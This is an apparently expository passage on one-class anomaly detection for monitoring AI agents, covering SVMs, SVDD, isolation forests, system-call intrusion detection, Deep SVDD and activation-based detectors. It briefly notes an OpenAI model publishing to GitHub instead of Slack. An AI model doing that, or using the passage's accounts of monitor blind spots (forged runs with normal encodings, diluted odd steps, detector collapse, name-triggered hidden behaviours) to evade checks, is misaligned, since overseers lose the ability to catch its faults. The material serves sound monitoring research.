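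$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho}\; \tfrac12\|w\|^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle w, \Phi(x_i)\rangle \ge \rho - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and $\rho$ is an offset (not the density level of the previous section). The hyperplane lies at a distance $\rho/\|w\|$ from the origin, so increasing $\rho$ or shortening $w$ moves it towards the data and shrinks the accepted region.

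The derivation follows the same steps as for the ball. The Lagrangian is

$$L = \tfrac12\|w\|^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \xi_i - \sum_i \alpha_i\left(\langle w, \Phi(x_i)\rangle - \rho + \xi_i\right) - \sum_i \beta_i \xi_i.$$

Setting its derivatives with respect to $w$, $\rho$ and $\xi_i$ to zero gives $w = \sum_i \alpha_i \Phi(x_i)$, $\sum_i \alpha_i = 1$ and $\alpha_i = 1/(\nu n) - \beta_i$. Substituting these back gives the dual problem:

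$$\min_\alpha\; \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i, x_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le \frac{1}{\nu n}, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

A new point $x$ gets the value

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x),$$

and the detector accepts it if $f(x) \ge \rho$. The novelty score is $\rho - f(x)$. Any training point whose weight is strictly between 0 and the cap lies exactly on the boundary, so the value of $f$ there gives $\rho$. In effect, the detector measures how similar a new run is to a weighted set of borderline and outlying training runs. It can discard the rest of the training data.

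A one-class SVM detects normal behaviour by putting its weight on the least normal training examples. *Rejoinder* (Moguerza and Muñoz, 2006) offers a statistical explanation. If we already had a function $g$ that ranked points in the same order as the density does, we could find the lowest-ranked share $\nu$ by dividing a total weight of 1 among the training points, with the same cap on each, to make $\sum_i \alpha_i g(x_i)$ as small as possible. The weight would go to the points with the lowest density. The one-class SVM solves nearly the same problem, but it must also learn the ranking function, and it penalises long vectors $w$ to keep that function simple. It needs only the order of the points, not the density itself.

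### Why the two methods agree

Without a kernel, the two methods can disagree badly. For the five payment delays and $\nu = 0.5$, the plain one-class SVM puts weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 on delays of 0, 1 and 2 days. It accepts every delay of 2 days or more, even one of ten years, because a flat boundary on the original scale cannot enclose the data.

With a Gaussian kernel, $k(x, x) = 1$ for every point, so $\Phi$ places all points on a sphere of radius 1. All similarities are positive, so the points lie in a single orthant, the many-dimensional version of a quadrant. As Schölkopf and colleagues point out, a hyperplane can therefore separate any data set from the origin. The hyperplane cuts a cap off the sphere, and so does a ball centred near the data.

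The algebra confirms that the two caps are the same. With a kernel, the first term of the SVDD dual becomes $\sum_i \alpha_i k(x_i, x_i)$. If $k(x, x)$ is constant, so is this term, because the weights sum to 1. Maximising what is left means minimising $\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j k(x_i, x_j)$, which is the one-class SVM's problem apart from the factor of one half. The weights are therefore identical. The squared distance from a new point to the centre of the ball is

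$$\|\Phi(x) - c\|^2 = k(x, x) - 2f(x) + \|c\|^2.$$

Only the middle term varies with $x$, so a point is close to the centre exactly when $f(x)$ is large, and the two methods accept the same region.

On the five payments, a Gaussian kernel with a width of 2.5 days gives weights of about 0.31, 0.29 and 0.40 to the payments at 0, 3 and 10 days, with an offset of 0.450. $f$ is about 0.50 at 1 and 2 days, 0.31 at 5 days and 0.41 at 10 days. The accepted region is the interval from 0 to 3 days, which the plain ball did not give. Moving the last payment from 10 days to 100 leaves this region unchanged, because the distance between points on the sphere is bounded.

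Schölkopf and colleagues also tried the method on the 2,007 test images from a collection of handwritten digits known to contain mislabelled and badly cropped examples. They added each image's label to its pixels as ten extra numbers, because a neat 7 labelled as a 1 looks unremarkable without its label. With $\nu$ set to 5%, most of the 20 images with the highest novelty scores were atypical or mislabelled.

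### What ν controls

Schölkopf and colleagues proved that $\nu$ limits two shares of the training set:

$$\frac{\text{training points outside}}{n} \;\le\; \nu \;\le\; \frac{\text{support vectors}}{n}.$$

The proof uses only the cap and the fact that the weights sum to 1. Every point outside the region has a weight of exactly $1/(\nu n)$, so the weights of more than $\nu n$ such points would add up to more than 1. Each support vector has a weight of at most $1/(\nu n)$, so at least $\nu n$ support vectors are needed for the weights to sum to 1. The formal statement also requires a nonzero offset, which a Gaussian kernel ensures. In the hand-worked ball, 40% of the points are outside and 60% are support vectors, on either side of $\nu = 50\%$.

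As the sample grows, both shares converge to $\nu$ with probability 1 if the points are drawn independently from a distribution with no discrete components and the kernel is analytic and not constant, as the Gaussian is. Counts of an agent's tool calls violate the condition on the distribution because they are discrete, and thousands of runs may produce exactly the same list of numbers. The two inequalities still hold for such data, but the shares need not approach $\nu$.

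When $\nu$ is very small, the penalty for leaving out a point is so large that the region contains every training point. When $\nu$ approaches 1, the constraints force every weight to equal $1/n$, and $f$ becomes the average similarity to all training points. With a suitably scaled kernel, that average is a kernel density estimate, also known as a Parzen window estimate. Values in between require less computation than the density estimate, which compares each new run with every training run. With 4,000 training runs and $\nu = 0.05$, there may be only a few hundred support vectors to compare with each new run.

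The guarantee covers the runs used in training. New normal runs can fall outside the boundary more often, by an amount that depends heavily on the kernel width. Schölkopf and colleagues' bound for new data applies to a slightly enlarged region.

### Kernel width

Refitting the five payments with $\nu = 0.5$ and different widths gives very different regions:

| Width | Delays accepted (days) | Training points outside | Support vectors |
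|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 to 1, 2 to 3, and exactly 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2.5 days | 0 to 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Very large | 1 to 7.4 | 2 | 3 |

With a width of 1 day, the detector accepts a payment after 10 days and rejects one after a day and a half. As the width shrinks, each training point becomes similar only to itself. The weights all become $1/n$, and the region shrinks to the training points. No training run is then outside the region, and virtually every new run raises an alarm if the measurements are continuous. The inequalities for $\nu$ still hold, so checking them does not reveal this failure.

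At the other extreme, when $\sigma$ is much larger than the distances between points, the Gaussian kernel is approximately $1 - \|x - y\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Similarity then depends only on squared distance, in a straight-line relationship, so the method reproduces the plain ball, including the empty region inside it.

The kernel width and $\nu$ also interact. In a two-dimensional example, Schölkopf and colleagues found that a few points in one corner had almost no effect on the boundary at $\nu = 0.5$. Either lowering $\nu$ to 0.1 or narrowing the kernel at $\nu = 0.5$ made those points affect the boundary.

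None of this shows that the method finds the minimum-volume set, even with plenty of data. It looks for a region that is small in the feature space, where size depends on the kernel. Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, supplied the missing proof for Gaussian kernels. They hold the strength of the penalty on complicated functions, written $\lambda$, fixed as the sample grows, and let the width shrink towards zero. The width has to shrink slowly enough for sampling error to vanish too. In a suitable scaling, the function that the SVM learns then converges to

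$$f(x) \to \begin{cases} \dfrac{h(x)}{2\lambda} & \text{if } h(x) \le 2\lambda, \\[4pt] 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the density of normal data. The function follows the density where data are sparse and is flat where they are dense. Thresholding it at any level on the sloping part recovers the corresponding density level set in the limit, provided the density is bounded and the data lie in a bounded region.

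The theorem is less useful for a log of fixed size. Its constants depend on properties of the data in ways that Vert and Vert do not spell out, so it gives a rate at which to shrink the width but no starting value. The guaranteed convergence is also slow. With $d$ measurements and the smoothest densities that the bound distinguishes, the error in the quantity being minimised falls roughly as $n^{-2/(4+3d)}$. Halving it takes about 32 times as much data with two measurements and about 130,000 times as much with ten. This is an upper bound, so the actual error may be smaller.

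### Tuning without anomalies

An engineer with labelled examples of both classes would try several widths and keep the one that made the fewest mistakes on held-out data. With only normal data, the engineer can measure false alarms but not missed anomalies, and a detector that accepts everything raises no false alarms. Comparing the sizes of the regions as well does not help if the comparison uses the training points. On the five payments, the 1-day width covers all five points with a total length of 2 days, while the 2.5-day width covers four points with a length of 3 days. The 1-day region is overfitted but scores better on both measures, and its weakness shows only when a new payment arrives after a day and a half.

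Thomas and colleagues address this by using held-out normal data for two purposes. They first found that setting $\nu$ to the desired alarm rate can work poorly. On 1,000 points from a two-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians, no kernel width approximated the true 95% region well with $\nu = 0.05$. Vert and Vert's result suggests a reason. In their scaling, the SVM's own boundary lies at $f = 1$, where the limiting function flattens out, so small errors in $f$ can move the boundary a long way.

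The remedy is to set $\nu$ much higher than the alarm rate and then move the threshold. At $\nu = 0.4$, the flat part covers only about the densest 60% of the data, and the edge of the 95% region falls on the slope. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the normal data at random, with 80% for training and 20% held out.
2. For each candidate width, fit the one-class SVM to the training part with $\nu = 0.4$.
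3. Discard the fitted offset and choose a new one that accepts 95% of the held-out points. Do the same for a range of nearby targets, from 91% to 99%, and estimate the volume of each region.
4. Keep the width that gives the smallest volumes over that range.

A single random split adds noise, so Thomas and colleagues repeat the procedure on several splits, subtract each resulting function's offset from it, and average the results.

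On the two-Gaussian mixture, the recalibrated SVM did better over a wide range of widths than the standard method did at its best width, even though that width was chosen by comparing the results with the true region. The recalibrated SVM also did better when uniformly scattered outliers replaced 5% of the data. It performed about as well as a kernel density estimate with a threshold when there were two or three measurements, and clearly better when there were four to eight.

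Recalibrating only the offset also lets an operator rank alarms by severity, because the resulting regions are always nested. Running the standard method with $\nu = 0.05$ and again with $\nu = 0.01$ solves two separate optimization problems, and neither region is guaranteed to contain the other. A run could therefore raise an alarm at the more lenient setting, $\nu = 0.01$, and pass at the stricter one, $\nu = 0.05$.

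All these tests measured how closely the estimated region matched the true one, or how much normal data it contained, and none counted the anomalies caught. The simulated data were also simple and had few dimensions, as the volume estimates require. The detector is also slower, because with 3,200 training runs, $\nu = 0.4$ means at least 1,280 support vectors, compared with at least 160 for $\nu = 0.05$, and averaging several models multiplies the computation.

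If an operator has a few known bad runs, Tax and Duin's method can also use them as negative examples to tighten the ball. A dozen forged invoices, for example, could help to place the boundary.

### Isolation forests and nearest-neighbour distance

An *isolation forest* uses neither distances nor kernels. It builds many random trees. Each tree repeatedly picks a measurement and cuts the data at a random value between the smallest and largest remaining. Unusual points tend to end up alone after few cuts, so a low average number of cuts means a high novelty score. On the five payments, the first cut separates the 10-day payment from the rest 70% of the time, because 7 of the 10 days in the range lie between 3 and 10. That payment takes 1.3 cuts on average to isolate, and the 2-day payment takes 3.4. A new payment after 6 days takes 2.2, since it sometimes ends up with the 10-day payment and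 sometimes with the 3-day one. The method is fast, has no width to tune, and gives the same results whether amounts are in pounds or pence. But each cut uses only one measurement, so the method can be slow to pick out a run in which each measurement is ordinary and only the combination is strange.

*Nearest-neighbour* detectors score a new run by its distance to the closest normal run, or to the $k$-th closest. They need no fitting, and the normal region can take any shape. With $k = 1$, a payment after 6 days scores 3 and a payment after 1.5 days scores 0.5. A payment after 9.9 days scores only 0.1, because one odd payment in the log makes nearby payments look normal. With $k = 2$, its score rises to 6.9. The detector has to keep every training run and search through them for each new one, while an SVM keeps only its support vectors. A single distance threshold also applies to all kinds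 of work, so if the agent handles routine bills in nearly identical ways and building projects in very varied ones, most of the false alarms will come from the building projects. As with the Gaussian kernel, the scores depend on how the operator scales the measurements, since the scaling sets how many pounds count as much as one day in the distance.

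## Turning an agent's actions into points a detector can compare

A detector compares *encodings* of runs, which are the lists of numbers or symbols that an operator computes from them. If two runs have the same encoding, every detector in the previous section gives them the same novelty score. The encoding therefore limits what can count as novel, whether the operator uses an SVM or an isolation forest. Computer security researchers also had to choose an encoding in the 1990s, when they began to monitor programs much as operators now monitor agents.

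### Monitoring programs by their system calls

A program must send a request to the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. Each request is a *system call*. Like an agent's tool call, it has a name, arguments and a result.

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, kept only the names of the calls and their order. They monitored programs that run with an administrator's privileges, which can do the most damage and behave more predictably than human users do. Their method slides a window along a normal trace and records which calls follow each call at a distance of one, two and so on up to $k$. For example, suppose $k = 3$ and the only normal trace is

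open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close.

The database then records that "read" can follow "open" at distance one, that "mmap" can follow "open" at distance two, and so on. If a new trace has "open" in place of the second "mmap", four of its pairs are missing from the database. A trace of $L$ calls has $k(L - (k+1)/2)$ pairs, which is 18 here, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

The main test was on sendmail, a program that sends and receives email. Forrest and colleagues wrote 112 messages to exercise as many of its normal functions as they could. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but, with a window of six, only about 1,500 distinct pairs. Hardly any new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls. The method needs the normal set to be small like this, because if normal use produced every possible pair, no pair could count as anomalous.

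Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, replaced the pairs with exact windows of ten calls. They scored each new window $u$ by its distance to the closest normal window,

$$d_{\min}(u) = \min_{v \,\in\, \text{normal}} d(u, v),$$

where $d(u, v)$ is the number of positions in which the two windows differ. This is a nearest-neighbour detector applied to sequences. A trace's score is the highest $d_{\min}$ of any of its windows, divided by the window length. A score of 0.7 therefore means that some window differs from every normal one in at least seven of its ten positions. Unlike a mismatch rate, this score does not fall when an attack is buried in a long stretch of normal calls.

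| Trace | Forrest and colleagues: mismatched pairs (window of 6) | Hofmeyr and colleagues: score (window of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on sendmail through the system log | 1.5% to 4.2% | 0.7 |
| Attack on sendmail through a command-line option | 4.1% | 0.6 |
| Attack on sendmail through a mail alias | 0.3% | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Attack on the printing program | 1.4% | 0.5 |
| Sendmail forwarding loop (a fault, not an attack) | 1.8% | 0.4 to 0.6 |
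| Other programs, compared with sendmail's database | 4.8% to 32.1% | 0.6 to 1.0 |

Hofmeyr and colleagues could not use the artificial messages to measure how often the monitor would raise false alarms, because those messages defined what was normal. They therefore traced the printing program in ordinary use on 77 computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where it handled 2,766 jobs in two weeks. They trained on 700 jobs and set the threshold as high as they could while still catching the one printing attack they had. The monitor raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day, and doubling the training data halved that rate. The experiment provides little evidence about recall, because it included only one attack, which was also used to set the threshold.

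Some of the false alarms pointed to real problems, such as a print job so large that the machine ran out of disk space. A program's code allows for such events, but they are not part of its normal work, and Hofmeyr and colleagues wanted to know about them. Normal behaviour also varied by site. The same printing program on the same operating system produced quite different windows at MIT and the University of New Mexico. In a comparison using shorter windows, the two sites shared only 141, which was 40% of New Mexico's windows and 29% of MIT's.

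Both papers list attacks that the method would probably miss. An attacker might exploit the moment between a privileged program creating a file and restricting access to it, while the program makes its usual calls. Someone with a stolen password might do only what a legitimate user would do. The windows also record only whether a pattern occurs, not how often. *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, by Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, compared ways of representing the same kind of data, including models based on relative frequencies.

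### The invoice agent in four encodings

The same encodings work for tool calls. R stands for reading an email, L for looking up a vendor, P for creating a payment and S for sending an email. We assume that every run in the company's log has the usual four steps, RLPS. The three-branch run is RLLLPPPS, and the forged-invoice run is RLPS.

| Encoding | Ordinary run | Three-branch run | Forged-invoice run |
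|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of R, L, P, S | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Windows of three calls | RLP, LPS | RLL, LLL, LLP, LPP, PPP, PPS | RLP, LPS |
| Average text embedding | Near the centre | Clearly shifted | Probably near the centre |
| Hidden activations | Near the centre | Probably shifted | Depends on the model |

Compared with the ordinary run, the three-branch run looks different in both counts and windows, and the forged-invoice run looks the same in both. Other runs differ in only one of them. If the agent pays first and looks up the vendor afterwards, the counts stay the same but both windows, RPL and PLS, are new. If the company reviews the three-branch run and adds it to the log, a run with three look-ups and thirty payments will have clearly unusual counts but no new windows, because a window of three is too short to match each payment with an earlier look-up.

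The symbols could also include an action's arguments. If the symbol for a payment included the account number, the forged-invoice run would be novel, but so would every legitimate run that paid a new supplier. Recording only whether the account matches the register, like the extra number in the first section, would avoid this problem, but the designer would have to anticipate the need for that check.

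The last two encodings depend less on such foresight. A *text embedding* is a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Hidden activations* are the intermediate numbers that the agent's own language model computes while producing its output.

In the three-branch run, six of the eight steps are look-ups or payments, compared with two of four in an ordinary run. This moves the average embedding halfway from the ordinary average to the midpoint between a look-up and a payment. The forged payment differs from an honest one in a few digits, so their embeddings may be nearly the same. A later section discusses this weakness.

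### One odd step among twenty

Averaging the embeddings of a run's steps turns every run into a vector of the same length, which an SVM or isolation forest needs as input. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested this on the planned steps of language-model agents. The normal runs came from two public datasets, one of business tasks such as banking and telecoms and the other of structured tool calls. To make anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three steps that were plausible on their own but wrong for the run.

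Advani reports each detector's *F1 score*, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| One-class SVM | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The variational autoencoder is a neural network whose reconstruction error serves as the novelty score, as in the 1995 motor monitor. The other two results are worse than they look, because the test set had 836 altered runs and 1,000 good ones, so random alarms would have had a precision of about 0.46. The one-class SVM flagged 71% of the altered runs, and its precision implies that it flagged a similar share of the good ones. Flagging every run would have given a higher F1, about 0.63.

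Advani's explanation is that averaging dilutes the odd step. Suppose a run has 20 steps and, for simplicity, each step's embedding is a single number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One odd step has 6 added to its value. A detector that scores each step separately would catch it easily. But the run's average rises by only 6/20 = 0.3. If the steps vary independently, the averages of normal runs have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$, so the average shifts by only about 1.3 standard deviations, compared with 6 for the single step. With a threshold that 5% of normal runs exceed, a detector that scores the average catches about 38% of runs with one such step.

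Steps in the same run also tend to be similar because they serve the same task. If a component shared by all steps in a run accounts for a quarter of the variance, the averages have a standard deviation of 0.54, the shift is under 0.6 standard deviations, and recall drops to about 14%.

Dilution probably explains only part of Advani's results, because many of the runs were short. In one published example, GPT-5 added two steps to a run of four, so the inserted steps made up a third of the average. The inserted steps also had to belong to the same domain as the rest. Many of them would have been ordinary in another run, and an average that ignores the task can't show that they were out of place.

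### Unusual steps, unusual runs and unusual steps for the task

One way to avoid dilution is to score each step separately and give the run the score of its strangest step, as Hofmeyr and colleagues did with windows. But a longer run then has more chances to raise a false alarm. If 5% of normal steps exceed the threshold and the steps are independent, 64% of normal 20-step runs will contain at least one that does. To flag only 5% of these runs, the threshold must be high enough that only about one normal step in 400 exceeds it. In the numerical example, that threshold is 2.8 standard deviations, which the odd step would still exceed more than 99.9% of the time.

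Scoring steps one at a time can't detect a novel run made up entirely of ordinary steps. In the three-branch run, each look-up and payment is ordinary, and only the number of them is novel. In the forged-invoice run, two steps are each normal but don't match each other. To detect such runs, a monitor has to encode either the relations between steps or the whole run.

A step can also be common in general but strange for the task. Suppose someone asks the invoice agent to list overdue bills, and it pays them. Payments make up a quarter of the steps in the log, so $p(\text{payment})$ is high, but $p(\text{payment} \mid \text{request to list bills})$ is low. OpenAI's model that published on GitHub instead of Slack is a similar case, since publishing on GitHub is routine for many coding agents. Conversely, the invoice agent's first payment in yen is unusual in general but expected if the request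 was to pay a Japanese supplier.

Advani calls a step that is wrong for its task a *contextual* anomaly, and one that is malformed or makes no sense in the sequence a *structural* anomaly. Trajectory Guard addresses the two with separate parts of its training objective. One network turns the task description into a list of 128 numbers, $v_{\text{task}}$. A second, recurrent network takes the steps in order and produces another 128 numbers, $v_{\text{run}}$. Training brings each task close to its own run and away from the runs of other tasks, using a *contrastive* loss:

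$$\max\{0,\; \|v_{\text{task}} - v_{\text{run}}\| - \|v_{\text{task}} - v_{\text{other}}\| + 1\}.$$

The loss is zero once the wrong run is at least 1 further away than the right one. A good run for one task serves as a kind of negative example for another, so the loss needs no labelled failures. A third network reconstructs the steps from $v_{\text{run}}$, and the loss also includes half of its error. A sequence with an unfamiliar order or composition should be harder to reconstruct.

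On a validation set, the contrastive loss alone gave an F1 of 0.82, the reconstruction loss alone 0.75, and the two together 0.92. The full model also scored 0.92 on the test runs. Two of the language-model judges that Advani tried scored 0.92 and 0.95, but took about 20 times as long per run.

These results support using the task and the order of steps, but they probably overstate how well the method would work in deployment. Advani chose the alarm threshold to maximise F1 on anomalies that GPT-5 had made in the same way as the test anomalies, whereas a strictly one-class monitor would have no anomalies to set its threshold with. Inserting steps also makes a run longer, which a sequence model can detect but an average cannot.

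Advani also tested the model on failures from outside sources. Recall was 0.86 on 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 0.92 on 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither source included normal runs, so the false-positive rate on these tests is unknown, and a detector that flagged everything in an unfamiliar format would have had perfect recall. F1 also fell with length, from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more, which Advani attributes to compressing every run into 128 numbers.

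### Deep SVDD and the collapse to a point

Trajectory Guard learns its encoding from comparisons between tasks and runs. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, proposed learning the encoding and the boundary together from normal examples alone. Their method, *Deep SVDD*, keeps the ball of ordinary SVDD but replaces the kernel with a neural network $\phi$, whose weights $W$ it trains to map normal data close to a centre $c$. The simpler of its two versions solves

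$$\min_W\; \frac1n \sum_i \|\phi(x_i; W) - c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_\ell \|W^\ell\|^2.$$

The second term, known as weight decay, penalises large weights in each layer $\ell$. The novelty score of a new point is its squared distance from the centre, $\|\phi(x; W) - c\|^2$. The other version has an explicit radius $R$ and a penalty for points outside it:

$$\min_{R, W}\; R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n} \sum_i \max\{0,\; \|\phi(x_i; W) - c\|^2 - R^2\} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_\ell \|W^\ell\|^2.$$

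The parameter $\nu$ plays the same role as in ordinary SVDD. After training, the monitor needs only the network and can discard the training runs.

The idea is that the network can bring varied normal examples together only by extracting what they have in common, so an example without those common features should land further away. But the network can also achieve a perfect fit by ignoring its input and mapping everything to $c$. Every run then scores zero, including every anomaly. Ruff and colleagues call this *hypersphere collapse*, and they identify three ways it can happen:

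- If training can move the centre, it can set every weight to zero. The network's output is then the same for all inputs, and the centre can move to that output.
- If a layer has a *bias*, a constant added regardless of the input, training can set that layer's weights to zero and use the bias to produce $c$.
- If a unit's output has an upper or lower limit other than zero, large weights can push it to that limit for every input. The constant output then acts as a bias for the next layer.

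The remedies are to fix the centre in advance at a point other than the output of a network whose weights are all zero, leave out bias terms, and use units without such limits. Before training on the one-class objective, Ruff and colleagues set the centre to the network's average output.

The problem appears in a small network that takes two numbers from an invoice run, the count of look-ups $l$ and the count of payments $p$, and outputs $w_1 l + w_2 p + b$. Every normal run has one of each, and the centre is fixed at 2. If the network has a bias, training can set $w_1 = w_2 = 0$ and $b = 2$, which sends every run to the centre. Weight decay favours this solution because both weights are zero. Without the bias, normal runs reach the centre only if the weights add up to 2, and light weight decay leads to roughly $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. The three-branch run then maps to 6 and scores $(6-2)^2 = 16$.

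But a run with no look-ups and two payments also maps to 2 and scores zero. The restrictions prevented total collapse but not the loss of this distinction, which an invoice monitor would need. The objective does not reward the network for keeping a distinction that never varies in normal data.

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD on two collections of images, treating one class at a time as normal. On handwritten digits, the simpler version averaged an AUROC of 0.95 over the ten classes, compared with 0.91 for SVDD with a Gaussian kernel. On small colour photographs, both averaged 0.65. The comparison slightly favoured the kernel method, because they chose the kernel's width using some labelled test images. Even so, the photograph results show that learned features are not necessarily useful.

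Later work has tried to remove the restrictions. Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, argue that leaving out biases may produce worse features. They propose two alternatives. One penalises the network when its outputs vary too little within a batch of training examples, and the other adds the task of predicting random labels, redrawn at every training step, to make the network less likely to give the same output for every input. *DASVDD* (2021) requires a second network to reconstruct the input from the encoding, which lets the centre move during training without leading to an all-zero solution. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse among the weaknesses of Deep SVDD, and criticises the method for setting the centre and radius by a rule of thumb.

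### Detection on internal activations

All the encodings so far, learned or not, start from the agent's visible actions. The model's hidden activations can differ even when those actions are the same. The payments in the ordinary run and the forged-invoice run look alike in the log, but the model copied the account number from the vendor register in the first and from the email in the second. If its activations reflect the source, a detector could separate the two runs without anyone thinking to compare the account numbers. Whether the activations reflect the source depends on the model and on which layer the operator examines.

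*Conversational Context Classification* (Pan, 2026) fitted one-class SVMs to the activations of two 3-billion-parameter models as they processed text about AI, with the aim of flagging unrelated requests, such as one for a margarita recipe. Some layers separated the two kinds of text well and others did not. The study used only 20 training and 20 test examples, and the difference in topic was obvious from the words alone, so it provides little evidence about cases where the visible text looks normal.

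Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran a harder test in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" or a similar name, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained "Bob" or a similar name. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer anyway. The detector had to identify when the model was in its Bob mode.

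The detectors were trained only on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested on hard questions with both kinds of name. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers only on easy cases. An earlier version of the test used just the two names, so a detector could succeed just because "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind and kept the names in the detectors' training data out of the test. On Mistral, this made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every set of questions except modular addition.

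A typical detector took the activations $x$ at one layer and computed their *Mahalanobis distance* from the average $\mu$ of the training activations,

$$\sqrt{(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training activations. This resembles the crude score that counts spreads from the average, but it also allows for correlations between measurements. Averaged over layers and sets of questions, it had an AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama.

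On questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, the figures were 0.83 and 0.75. This is good evidence that activations can carry information missing from the visible answer. It is weaker evidence that the detector detected the faulty reasoning itself, because the prompts still contained different kinds of names.

Results differ greatly between types of question, which the averages don't show. The table gives the mean AUROC over all the detectors tried, with the best single result in brackets.

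| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Population of cities | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

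Detection worked well on arithmetic, but on Llama it was close to chance for everything else. Problems with the model's training and the dataset explain some of these failures. Llama never properly learned the Bob behaviour on the hemisphere and science questions, so there was little to detect. In the science questions, the correct answer was also almost always "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, so even the Alice-like test cases differed sharply from the training data.

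The results on the sentiment questions are more troubling. Both models clearly learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name, yet the average detector did no better than chance. The best results, shown in brackets, are only somewhat reassuring because an operator without labelled anomalies would not know which detector or layer to choose.

Llama was the more capable of the two models and the harder to monitor, but two small models are too few to establish a trend. Johnston and colleagues conclude that a realistic benchmark for the intended use is necessary, because performance on one kind of task is a poor guide to performance on another.

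In their comparison of detectors, changing the encoding also affected the results more than changing the scoring rule. Across models, layers and sets of questions, the results of the Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbour method on the same activations had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was only 0.60 between the Mahalanobis detector and one built on *attribution* features, which estimate how much the model's answer would change if someone altered each of its internal components. Attribution features did worse overall but sometimes gave a modest signal where activations gave none. Simply joining the two lists of numbers did not improve detection.

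## Agent monitors trained only on normal runs

Most of the detectors described so far score each step or run as a single point. Several recent systems instead learn how one normal step leads to the next. Some measure how far a run strays from a learned path, while others compile a list of permitted moves and block everything else.

### The path of a successful run

Yeh and colleagues treat a run as a path through the hidden activations of the agent's model. Their method, OAT ("one-class agent tracing"), learns the paths of successful runs. It then scores each step of a failed run by its distance from the position OAT predicts for that step.

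The runs come from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool-use tasks. Qwen3.5-27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model, attempted 203 tasks and met every requirement on 103 of them. Yeh and colleagues discarded 12 failures that were not the agent's fault and marked the faulty steps in the other 88 by hand. The runs averaged about seven steps. The team trained the monitor on four-fifths of the successful runs and used the rest to decide when to stop training and where to set the threshold.

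OAT scores a run in four stages:

1. For each step $t$, average the last-layer activations over the text of that step and compress the result to 64 numbers, $h_t$.
2. Space the $T$ steps evenly between 0 and 1, so that step $t$ sits at $u_t = t/T$, and draw a smooth curve $X(u)$ through them, starting from the request.
3. Move along the curve from the request, updating a running summary $z$ of the path so far:
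$$z(u) = z(0) + \int_0^u f(v, z(v))\, dX(v).$$
Here $f$ is a small neural network. In practice the computer takes short moves, and at each one it adds $f$ times the change in $X$.
4. Convert $z(u_t)$ into expected activations $\hat h(u_t)$ and score the step by $e_t = \|h_t - \hat h(u_t)\|^2$.

Training adjusts $f$ and the conversions into and out of $z$ to make these scores small on successful runs. A simpler version computed the whole path from the request alone and did worse. That version allows only one path per request, but many tasks have several good solutions.

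The expected activations are a reconstruction rather than a forecast, because the curve $X$ passes through the step being scored. If $z$ has as many numbers as $h_t$, the model could copy $X$ and give every step, including the faulty ones, a score near zero. The training objective does not rule this out, just as Deep SVDD's objective does not rule out collapse. The trained model's scores carry some information about faults, so it did not copy $X$ perfectly.

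OAT also needs the finished run, because the spacing of the steps depends on how many there are, and the shape of the curve around each step depends on later steps. A recurrent network that predicts each step from the earlier ones could work during a run, but Yeh and colleagues found it less accurate.

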